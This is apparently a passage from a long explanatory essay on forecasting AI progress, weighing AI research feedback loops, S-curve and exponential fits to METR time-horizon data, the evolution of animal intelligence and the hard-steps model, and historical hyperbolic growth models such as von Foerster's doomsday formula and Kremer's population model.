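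They have almost no direct evidence on how much each added point of AI capability speeds up engineers. For a rough figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower on Epoch's index and came out when AI gave engineers no clear speed-up. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with AI. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% a point, short of 15% even though the engineers probably overestimated their speed-up. METR's autumn study doesn't obviously change this. Anthropic employees' estimates of their speed-up had tripled to about 12-fold in roughly half a year, while the company's own index probably rose about 15 points. If those points are comparable with Epoch's, the gain was about 8% a point.

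The result depends on the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which could easily be wrong. That figure comes from a 2024 study of the first stage of training, and Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold for the whole process. Using the tenfold estimate roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to between 7% and 8% a point, so a 9% gain would pass it. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

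In a July 2026 research note for METR introducing the paper, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems right, so the 15% threshold should not be taken as evidence that such an acceleration is far off.

Even if an estimate of r or e is correct today, it might not stay correct. Suppose two stages of training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that stage's compute to a tenth reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and cutting it to zero reduces the total to 50. Progress in that stage may be very fast while it lasts, but the whole process can never become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think spurts are likely. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) makes a related comparison with a robot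 that helps to pick apples, starting with the low-hanging ones.

Neither calculation counts another way AI progress can speed up. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their numbers partly because they expect it to be slower, but it could still matter a great deal over twenty years.

### Thorstad's objections

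In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for runaway growth needs much better evidence than its defenders have offered. His reasons are that ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, physical limits will eventually constrain growth, and exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

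Eth and Davidson agree that ideas get harder to find, and r already takes this into account. The standard example is computer chips, which have needed more and more researchers to keep improving at the same pace. But Davidson earlier estimated that the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. That estimate may be somewhat too high, but it illustrates how a field can need exponentially more research and still have an r well above one.

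The objection about slow steps is harder to answer. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and training a new model can take months. Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. A 30-fold gain in efficiency might also allow a company to cut a two-month training run to three weeks and still use ten times as much effective compute.

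This reply relies on better algorithms continuing to help when hardware is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the most extreme case, new algorithms eventually help only runs too large for the available hardware, and progress stalls. Perhaps, though, researchers found algorithms suited to large runs only because companies kept scaling up, and would otherwise have found ones suited to smaller runs. An attempt to measure how well extra research labour can replace computing power for experiments was inconclusive.

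Eth and Davidson accept that r must fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits. They see no reason to expect those limits just above human level, since humans are merely the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. Whether linear gains would prevent runaway growth depends on how much research each gain adds. Cunningham and colleagues couldn't find good data on that.

Thorstad makes a strong case against growth that keeps accelerating through dozens of doublings, but a weaker one against a short burst. In the 10% example, ability grows a thousandfold in the first 26 months, so a bottleneck in month 27 would come too late to prevent that.

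### Calling the ceiling too early

Forecasters who know that growth must end can also wrongly expect it to end now. The blogger Scott Alexander collects examples in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. In countries with falling birth rates, he writes, the United Nations kept projecting that the decline would soon slow, but it continued at the same rate. In successive editions of its annual *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency projected that solar installations would level off, but they kept growing.

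Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. His post also includes trends that levelled off. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, partly because nobody wanted to pay for anything faster. South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling last year.

A ceiling on growth is hard to detect while the quantity is still far below it. On an S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 5% lower than at the start, which would be too small a difference to see in data as noisy as METR's on Anthropic.

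Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, tried to find the ceiling by treating AI history as a sum of S-curves, one for each wave of research. Their formula for the total at time t is

L(t) = a₀ + the sum over waves of aᵢ ÷ (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

where a₀ is the starting level and each wave has a ceiling a, a midpoint m when it grows fastest, and a width w. They fitted it to the number of notable AI systems up to 2023. The midpoints came out at 1957, 1993 and 2024, and they concluded that the present wave would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough started another.

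This forecast is of the number of systems, not their ability, so the best model adds as much to the count as a minor one. It is also unstable, because the result depends on whether the systems are fitted together or by type of organisation. The fit to the total gives the present wave a ceiling of about 1,665 systems, while separate fits for universities, companies and joint projects have ceilings that add up to about 1,190. Each of the three separate fits also reaches its midpoint earlier than the fit to the total. Systems from other kinds of organisation might explain some of these differences, but probably not all.

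Jin and colleagues take the good fit of their formula as evidence against exponential growth. A formula from the study of financial bubbles, in which growth speeds up towards a critical date, fitted their main series almost equally well. The two formulas scored 168.9 and 168.6 on a standard measure that penalises extra complexity, where lower is better. The same history therefore supports both a levelling-off and an acceleration towards a critical date, and Jin and colleagues chose between them based on the shape they expected to find.

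*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (February 2026), by a team that Alexander places at the Wharton business school, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons. It concluded that they had already passed the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up in absolute terms. On an S-curve that point lies halfway to the ceiling, so the fit implied that time horizons had less than one doubling left. METR's figures at the time showed them doubling every three or four months.

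According to Astral Codex Ten, the next model departed from the curve. Claude Mythos Preview then reached the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. The team had said it wanted to locate the inflection point, not to forecast accurately, but the location of the inflection point implies a forecast. The fitting method may have contributed to the mismatch, because it minimised squared errors in the horizons instead of their logarithms, which gave a few of the longest horizons most of the influence. The conference version, *Position*, notes that METR's own S-curve fits had put the inflection point far in the future.

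### How long will a trend last?

Alexander suggests a default for anyone who doesn't understand what drives a trend: expect it to last about as long again as it already has. He calls this Lindy's Law. The reasoning is that a person who comes across a trend at a random moment is equally likely to be in its first half or its second. For a trend that has lasted a years,

chance of lasting at least y more years = a ÷ (a + y)

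Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so a is 7. The chance that the trend lasts at least two more years is 7 ÷ 9, or 78%, which leaves the 22% chance he gives for it ending sooner. The median is seven more years. The same formula gives a 23% chance that the trend will last until 2050, and an 80% interval of nine months to 63 years for the time remaining.

The rule is perfectly calibrated over the full life of any finished trend, whatever its length. If a forecaster had applied it every day, the trend would have outlasted the median guess on half of those days and fallen short on the other half. The 22% figure would also have held. But the rule has no skill, because it gives the same answer for a seven-year-old trend that will end tomorrow as for one that will last another century. When the airspeed record reached its peak, the rule would have given even odds that aircraft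 would keep getting faster for several more decades.

It also requires that people ask at a random moment. But they usually ask how long a trend will last after it has become famous, when it may be well past its midpoint.

A bigger problem is when to start counting. Alexander's rule estimates how long it will be until a trend changes shape from how long it has been since the last change. AI progress changed pace around 2024. Counting from then gives even odds of another change by about 2028 and cuts the chance of the present pace lasting until 2050 to roughly 8%. The next change could as easily be a speed-up as a slowdown. The rule is a reasonable response to an unexplained claim that AI is about to level off, but it doesn't justify projecting today's growth rate to 2050.

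### What survives a change of curve

A good way to test any result from a fitted curve is to fit a different curve to the same data and see whether the result changes. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's results, fits four curves. In the first, ability rises in a straight line, which means exponential growth in hours. The second and third, a quadratic and a power law, can accelerate, and the fourth is an S-curve. All four fit the existing results about equally well.

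The exponential curve reaches a time horizon of one month in September 2028, ten months after the quadratic curve does in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years of human work, a threshold associated with the AI Futures Model of AI timelines, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029, which are 31 months apart. The S-curve almost never reaches either horizon. The author also tried a formula in which the time horizon becomes infinite on a specific date, but the estimated date barely differed from the one assumed at the start because METR's data contained no information about it.

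Errors in a curve's level affect the forecast less than errors in its shape. The reanalysis also redefines the 80% time horizon to allow for unusually hard tasks, which shortens the horizons roughly tenfold. On the curves that keep rising, this delays the forecast dates by only 10 to 20 months, because a tenfold difference is just over three doublings.

Forecasts of growth over the next year remain fairly reliable. In the opening example they range from 8-fold to 10-fold. Even these could be badly wrong if progress follows an S-curve close to its ceiling, as the February 2026 fit wrongly implied. The order of milestones is also reliable, since any curve that keeps rising passes a one-month horizon before a one-year horizon. A forecast based on a single doubling time is unreliable because only an exponential has one. Forecasts of blow-up dates, ceilings and the level of ability in 2050 are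 unreliable too.

An exponential is still useful as a bound. Starting from the same level and growth rate, a curve whose growth rate rises reaches a given milestone sooner than the exponential, and one whose growth rate falls reaches it later or never. A forecaster can therefore treat the exponential's date as the latest possible one if confident that the growth rate of AI progress won't fall, or as the earliest if confident that it won't rise.

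## Does the evolution of animal intelligence supply a trend to extend?

The evolution of animal intelligence doesn't supply a growth rate that anyone can extend to AI, although a longer record would be useful because a few years of test scores can't determine the shape of a curve. Most groups of mammals show no steady rise in relative brain size, and humans may have appeared when they did by luck. Much of the shape of the best-known curves from first life to computers comes from how people chose the points. Evolution took nervous systems from nothing to the human brain in less than a billion years, but this is better evidence of what is possible than of how soon it will happen.

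### Brain size over millions of years

Brains rarely fossilise, so researchers estimate the brain size of extinct animals from endocasts, which are casts of the inside of the skull. In *Evolution of the Brain and Intelligence* (1973), the psychologist Harry Jerison compared living and fossil animals by their encephalization quotient (EQ):

EQ = actual brain mass ÷ brain mass expected for that body mass

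In his formula, expected brain mass rises with body mass to the power of two-thirds, so an animal eight times as heavy as another should have a brain four times as heavy. An EQ of 2 means a brain twice the expected size.

From the nineteenth century on, many naturalists believed that as mammals evolved, their brains grew steadily larger relative to their bodies, an idea biologists call the Marsh–Lartet rule. Textbooks often illustrated it with a series of fossil horses. *Digitized endocasts and brains* recently reported new scans of those horses' endocasts.

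Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, tested the rule on 1,504 mammal species, using a family tree to infer how each lineage had changed. They first had to correct the formula, because a fixed power such as two-thirds assumes that a 10% heavier body goes with the same percentage increase in brain mass in shrews and in elephants. The increase is about 44% smaller in the largest mammals than in the smallest, so the old formula underestimates the relative brain size of large mammals. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found a similar curve almost everywhere among 4,679 species from seven classes of animals, so older rankings by relative brain size probably need correcting well beyond mammals.

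With the better formula, Venditti and colleagues found a trend towards larger relative brains in only three orders of mammals: primates, carnivores and rodents. The trend was by far the strongest in primates, where it lasted more than 55 million years. Brain mass increased on over 80% of the branches of the primate family tree, while body mass increased on fewer than 65%. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals.

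A high rate of change doesn't imply high intelligence, though. The branch leading to Temminck's mouse, a small African rodent, changed at nearly 21 times the background rate. These rates measure the amount of change regardless of direction, so a lineage whose brain shrank quickly would score as highly as one whose brain grew equally quickly.

Even big-brained lineages did not all evolve large brains gradually. In elephants and their extinct relatives, brain size mostly stayed in proportion to body size. *Brain evolution in Proboscidea (Mammalia, Afrotheria) across the Cenozoic* found two exceptions, one in the late Oligocene and one in the early Miocene, between about 28 and 16 million years ago. Most researchers had also identified two rapid increases in the brain size of whales. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, showed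 that part of this pattern was spurious, because earlier studies had estimated body size differently for whales that lived before and after about 34 million years ago.

Brain size is also a weak proxy for intelligence, even after correcting for body size. EQ rises when a lineage evolves a smaller body and keeps the same brain size. It doesn't measure how densely a brain packs its neurons, how it connects them, or how much of it handles smell or movement instead of problem-solving. Crows, whose brains weigh only a few grams, make tools. EQ also leaves out what people learn from one another.

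### Driven and passive trends

The largest brains can keep getting larger even if evolution doesn't favour bigger ones. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared this to a drunkard staggering at random along a pavement with a wall on one side. He can't go past the wall, so over time he tends to end up further from it. If early animals started near the smallest workable brain, some of their descendants would have larger brains because there was little room for smaller ones.

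Biologists call this a passive trend. In a driven trend, increases are more common than decreases throughout the group, usually because natural selection favours them. In the 1990s, the biologist Daniel McShea proposed ways to tell the two apart. If a trend is driven, the smallest members of the group tend to get larger along with the biggest. Branches that start well away from the lower limit should also show a bias towards increase, and descendants should be larger than their ancestors more often than they are smaller.

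How brain size changes over time depends on whether increases are more likely than decreases. Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the minimum brain size, and at each step each moves up or down one notch with equal probability, except that none can go below the minimum. After 100 steps, the largest will be about 33 notches up, although half the lineages will still be within 7 notches of the minimum. After 400 steps, the largest will be about 66 notches up, so the second 33 notches took three times as long as the first. If each step instead had a 55% chance of being upward, the whole group would rise by about 10 notches every 100 steps.

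A driven trend would let a forecaster predict that the typical lineage will keep getting more intelligent for as long as the cause lasts. A passive trend would let her predict only that the record for intelligence will rise more and more slowly, not which lineage will hold it.

The primate results look like a driven trend, since increases in brain mass far outnumbered decreases. But across all mammals the apparent trend came entirely from the three orders, and life as a whole shows little sign of a drive towards intelligence. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) points out that bacteria contain about 70 gigatonnes of carbon, second only to plants, and that horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years with little change in form. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Measuring success by mass or survival time may be unfair to a young species, but a general drive towards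 intelligence should have affected more than a few branches of life.

### Would intelligence evolve again?

Gould also argued that branches survived by chance. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined replaying the tape of life from the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about 508 million years old, and doubted that anything like humans would appear again. Simon Conway Morris, who had described many of the same fossils, replied in *Life's Solution* (2003) that separate lineages repeatedly evolve the same solutions to the same problems. Image-forming eyes, for example, evolved perhaps 40 times, according to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025). If intelligence is like eyes in this respect, another lineage would probably have evolved it if humans had not.

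Evidence from distantly related animals partly supports Conway Morris. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, note that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and ravens, which split from our line about 300 million years ago, also use tools. A captive crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from our line about 100 million years ago, seem comparable to great apes in some respects.

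But these animals all had a common ancestor with neurons, which seem to have evolved only once, and evolving neurons could have been the hard part. The separate lineages could also have inherited some obscure feature that made large brains possible later. Eyes evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that their common ancestor already had. And octopus intelligence may work in a way that evolution couldn't have extended to human level. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat people at chess but adapt poorly to anything else.

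No animal outside the human line has evolved human-level intelligence, so we can't use convergent evolution to judge how hard the last stage was. Mills and colleagues argue that even this stage may not have been unique. They describe most differences between humans and other animals as matters of degree, and suggest that several hominin species could have reached similar intelligence before ours drove the others to extinction. That is possible, but those species were close relatives, so several cases among them would be weaker evidence than one case among octopuses.

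On balance, the record suggests that abilities like a crow's are not very hard to evolve once animals have neurons. Whether a replay of evolution would produce scientists is still an open question, and answering it would not settle how long they would take to evolve.

### The hard-steps model

Humans appeared about four and a half billion years after the Earth formed. The physicist Brandon Carter showed in 1983 why this might not be a typical time for intelligence to evolve. Anyone who asks how long intelligence takes to evolve must live on a planet where it evolved before the planet became uninhabitable. Even if it usually takes a trillion years, observers will find that it happened within a few billion on their own planet.

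Carter thought intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than the time available. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years, and we appeared roughly halfway through. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should have appeared much earlier. It would be a strange coincidence if it usually took about as long as a star lasts, because biology and the physics of stars have little to do with each other. If it usually takes far longer, the rare successes would tend to come fairly late in the available time, as ours did.

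To explain this, he proposed that the path to humans included a few hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. If a step takes a years on average and only T years are available, with a much longer than T, the chance that it happens in time is about T ÷ a. If n such steps have to happen in order,

chance that all n happen in time ∝ T^n

On the few planets where all n steps happen, they fall like points scattered at random over the available time, T. The average gap between consecutive steps, and between the last step and the end of that time, is T ÷ (n + 1), which does not depend on how difficult the individual steps are.

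The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with people who each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Suppose we hear only about those who succeed. Locks that would normally take 1, 10 or 100 hours all take about the same time in the successful attempts, because a slow attempt at any of them would have used up the hour. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an expected time of a million years would average only 0.2 to 0.3 hours in those attempts. We therefore can't tell from the successes which lock was nearly impossible.

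Cancer researchers use the same mathematics. According to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), they introduced the model in 1953 to describe how several unlikely mutations lead to a tumour, and the power law it predicts fits well enough that they sometimes use it to estimate the number of mutations. But they have data on millions of people, including those who never develop a tumour, while our data on the evolution of intelligence come from one planet.

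Carter first suggested one or two hard steps. Climate models now suggest that plants will die out in 1 to 1.9 billion years, long before the Sun burns out. Humans would then have appeared closer to the end of Earth's habitable period, which would allow more steps. With 5.5 billion years available and four hard steps, the average gap would be 1.1 billion years, close to the time that may remain. Carter raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

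The same objection applies to the early origin of life. Life seems to have appeared within a few hundred million years of the end of heavy asteroid bombardment. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) points out that if later steps were slow, only planets where life started early would have had time to produce observers. The early date might therefore be a condition of our existence. If so, we can't infer from it how readily life begins, though many people take it as a sign that life begins easily.

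### Did the environment set the pace?

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These steps are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and their spacing is roughly as even as Carter's model predicts. People have considered them improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once.

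A step might seem to have happened only once for other reasons. Over billions of years, other lineages that made the same step could have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The first lineage to succeed could also have taken the available food and space, or changed the planet so much that no other lineage could follow. Early photosynthesis, for instance, added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Complex cells captured photosynthetic bacteria more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had independently done something very similar within the past 140 million years.

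Mills and colleagues suggest that each step happened once the environment allowed it, rather than by luck. People can't live permanently with less than about 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere didn't reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, so humans couldn't have existed for the first 91% of the Earth's history. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen, which was too scarce for the first 52% of that history. If planets usually take billions of years to build up oxygen, intelligence could appear late everywhere and still be common.

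Oxygen can't explain everything. It had no part in the origin of life, and by some estimates there was enough for simple animals hundreds of millions of years before they appeared. There was also enough for humans for 400 million years before they existed. Mills and colleagues suggest that other changes, such as cooler seas and more nutrients, mattered too. They don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends that model, partly because it offers a simple explanation for why we see no sign of alien civilisations, namely that few planets are lucky enough to produce one.

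Neither model gives a rate at which intelligence itself tends to improve, so choosing between them does little to help find a trend. In Carter's model the dates of the great steps depend on luck, and in the alternative they depend largely on the chemistry of the air and oceans.

### From evolved minds to artificial ones

Some people use evolution to argue that human-level AI can't be far off. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both reasoned that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this assumes intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. They imagine a universe in which only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. The intelligent beings who evolved there could make the same argument with the same confidence, but they would be wrong to assume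 that intelligence was easy to evolve.

How much we can infer from our own existence depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people exist (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room. You are one of them and know the setup, but not your room number. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists, so heads and tails are still equally likely. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% would be after tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more people. You would start out thinking tails 100 times as likely, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms would bring you back to even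 odds.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because more planets would then contain observers like us. It could outweigh almost any amount of biological evidence, which many people will see as a reason to distrust it. It also implies that if there is any chance of infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that they exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence doesn't settle how easily intelligence evolves, so the biological evidence counts.

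Under the self-sampling assumption, Shulman and Bostrom find moderate support for the argument from evolution to AI. Octopuses and crows are evidence against the idea that it is very hard to evolve fairly clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems. The hard-steps model also limits how many hard steps there could have been. With seven steps and 1.1 billion habitable years left, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. The model suggests at most one hard step in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

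One hard step may still be enough to undermine the argument, since the model limits the number of steps but not their difficulty. But a step that was hard for evolution needn't be hard for engineers, who can try designs that no animal could have reached through a series of small, useful changes. Today's AI systems provide much more direct evidence about the prospects for AI than anything in the fossil record.

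### Milestones from first life to computers

The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to put biology and technology on one curve. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted the time between major events, from the early universe to the internet, and the intervals grew shorter. One of his charts used 27 milestones compiled by the physicist Theodore Modis, from the formation of the Milky Way 10 billion years ago to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a similar list, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc.

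Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a formula to both lists. Kurzweil had called the acceleration exponential, but Korotayev found that it was hyperbolic. For Modis's list,

milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)

This formula gives about one milestone per thousand years around AD 29, one per century around 1829, and an infinite rate in 2029. Fitting Panov's list gave almost the same formula, with the rate becoming infinite in 2027. Each fit accounted for about 99.9% of the variation in the rate (R² ≈ 0.999).

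A list can produce this curve even if nothing has accelerated. Suppose someone picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million, and so on down to last year. The interval after each event is 90% of the time between that event and today, so the rate of events rises hyperbolically and becomes infinite today. The result would be the same whatever the events were, and a list made this way in the year 1000 would have shown the rate becoming infinite that year.

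In Modis's list, every milestone except the last is between 25% and 66% as far back as the one before it. People could easily choose milestones with roughly this spacing without meaning to, because they know more about recent events and tend to give them more importance. A rough calculation suggests that a hyperbola would fit even events spaced at random within those limits with an R² of about 0.998. The excellent fit is therefore weak evidence of a law of nature.

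The level of detail also changes along the list. Modis counts the first vertebrates, land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles as parts of one milestone, 430 million years ago. Later in the list, the first orangutan is a milestone, and so are techniques for starting fire. Someone who split up the first group, or who was more interested in insects than apes, would have listed more milestones in the distant past. Counts of supposed hard steps vary for the same reason. Carter began with two, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler listed ten, and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes Hanson's list of nine, the last of which lies in the future.

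Korotayev's best reply is that the two lists were independent. Modis worked in Geneva from English-language sources and Panov in Moscow from mostly Russian ones, and neither knew of the other's work. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date on both lists. Korotayev says he strongly doubted many of the milestones and their dates, and took the lists seriously only when he found they produced nearly identical curves. He repeated the analysis in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025).

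Independence rules out copying, but not a shared habit of choosing fewer events the further back people look. If two people choose largely different events and get the same curve, the curve may come from how they choose. The end date is suspicious too, because Panov's own calculation put the singularity in 2004 and he first presented his results in November 2003. The monk's method would also produce a hyperbola that ends close to its publication date.

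Korotayev interprets the date of around 2029 as a turning point after which change slows down, not as a moment of infinite progress. One of his reasons is that world population, which once followed a similar curve, began to depart from it in the early 1970s. So people who accept the same milestones and the same formula can still disagree about whether change will speed up or slow down. A better test would fix the definition of a milestone in advance and have people who don't know the hypothesis pick the events.

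### What carries over to AI

Human evolution shows that ordinary matter can support human-level intelligence, just as birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible. Octopuses and crows suggest that more than one kind of brain can support flexible behaviour, so engineers may have several routes to AI. This evidence counts against the claim that AI is impossible, but it doesn't show when AI will arrive.

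Evolution also provides a very rough estimate of how much computation might be enough to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons at any time. Simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. (Their stated inputs seem to put the lower figure nearer 10^34.) The fastest supercomputer when they wrote could perform 10^16. Forecasters have since used evolution's computation as a high-end estimate when projecting AI timelines. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

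Much of that waste occurs because natural selection favors reproductive success rather than intelligence itself. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so it spreads only if it helps an animal leave more offspring. Selection also acts on all other traits at the same time, including resistance to parasites, and lethal mutations keep recurring because nothing records that they failed before. Engineers, by contrast, can test for intelligence directly and keep a record of their failures.

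Animal intelligence evolves so much more slowly than AI improves that even the fastest biological trend is useless for a fifty-year projection. The human brain is three to four times as large as those of other great apes, according to *From fossils to mind*. If our ancestors' brains grew 3.5-fold at a steady rate over the past six million years, they grew by about 0.001% every fifty years. METR's time horizons for AI have doubled within months. AI developers can also copy an improved model to thousands of machines in a day and adopt methods that a rival has published, while distantly related animals, such as crows and octopuses, can't inherit traits from each other.

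## Does the acceleration of human history supply a trend to extend?

World population and economic output grew at a rising rate for most of the past ten thousand years, so they look like a better trend to extend than the size of animal brains. The best-known attempt to extend that trend gave a date that has just passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

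population = 1.79 × 10^11 ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This is hyperbolic growth, and population becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. The three researchers worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and their choice of a Friday the 13th suggests they were joking about the date. But the formula fitted nearly two thousand years of data with a typical error of only 7%.

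| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years, the world had more people than the formula predicted. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday. It fell below the prediction soon afterwards, and by 2020 it was less than a third of the predicted figure.

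The forecast's failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate. In the formula, the growth rate equals 0.99 divided by the years left, so it should have risen from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, writes that it peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. It dropped below the formula's rate during the 1970s, but population was already far enough above the curve to stay there for about another twenty years, so the forecast would still have looked accurate in 1990 to someone who checked only the totals.

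Von Foerster and his colleagues had two arguments for trusting the date. One was that going from 1958 to 2027 extended two thousand years of data by only 4%. But population had doubled only four or five times in those two thousand years, and the formula required infinitely many more doublings before 2027. The other was that forecasts made with the formula would have become steadily more accurate. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Each margin is between about 14% and 26% of the time that was left, so the margins shrink mostly because the date gets closer.

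### Why population growth sped up and then slowed

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained why such a formula could work for so long. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an idea once someone has it. Technology should then improve at a rate proportional to the number of people. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population rises to whatever level the available technology can support, so better technology leads to more people rather than higher incomes per person.

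If A is the level of technology, p is population, g is each person's inventiveness and s is land's share of output, the two assumptions are

growth rate of A = g·p

p is proportional to A^(1/s)

Kremer put land's share at no more than about a third, so technology that is 1% better can support about 3% more people. Combining the equations gives

growth rate of p = g·p ÷ s

A population twice as large therefore grows twice as fast. This is almost exactly the 1960 formula, with an exponent of 1 instead of 0.99.

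In Kremer's data, which go back to one million BC, each additional billion people was associated with roughly half a percentage point more population growth per year. He also points to a natural experiment that began around 10,000 BC, when melting ice sheets raised sea levels and largely cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. By 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology, in exact order of land area, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If land area made no difference, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120.

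Kremer's model fits the order of the regions better than it fits their population densities. To explain how densely people lived in the Old World in 1500, Kremer needed population to affect growth about six times as strongly as it did in his historical data. Even then, his calculation gave the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated population density. The regions also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate. The comparison supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, but it doesn't confirm the exact formula.

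Kremer's fuller model also explains the slowdown. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improved quickly enough, output per person rose. As people became richer, they had fewer children, even though technology could have supported more people. This was partly because education and higher wages meant that parents gave up more income when they spent time raising children. In most countries, the birth rate fell without the government controls, perhaps heavy taxes on large families, that von Foerster and his colleagues had thought would be needed.

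Kremer wrote after the slowdown had begun, so he explained it rather than predicted it. Even then, his main statistical test found little evidence of a break in 1970, though a simpler version did find one. He believed the slowdown was real because he knew its cause. In the 1970s, birth rates would have given better grounds for rejecting the 1960 forecast than a statistical test of the population curve.

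### Hanson's sequence of eras

History may instead have accelerated in a few jumps, with steady growth in between. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models world output over the past two million years as a series of eras of exponential growth, though in Hanson's preferred version one era can blend gradually into the next.

| Era | Doubling time of world output | Became the larger part of the economy |
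|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The date for industry is so late because the model blends industry slowly with farming. Hanson suggested that a new era might become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In each of his eras, the economy grew more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. If the next jump were similar in size, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

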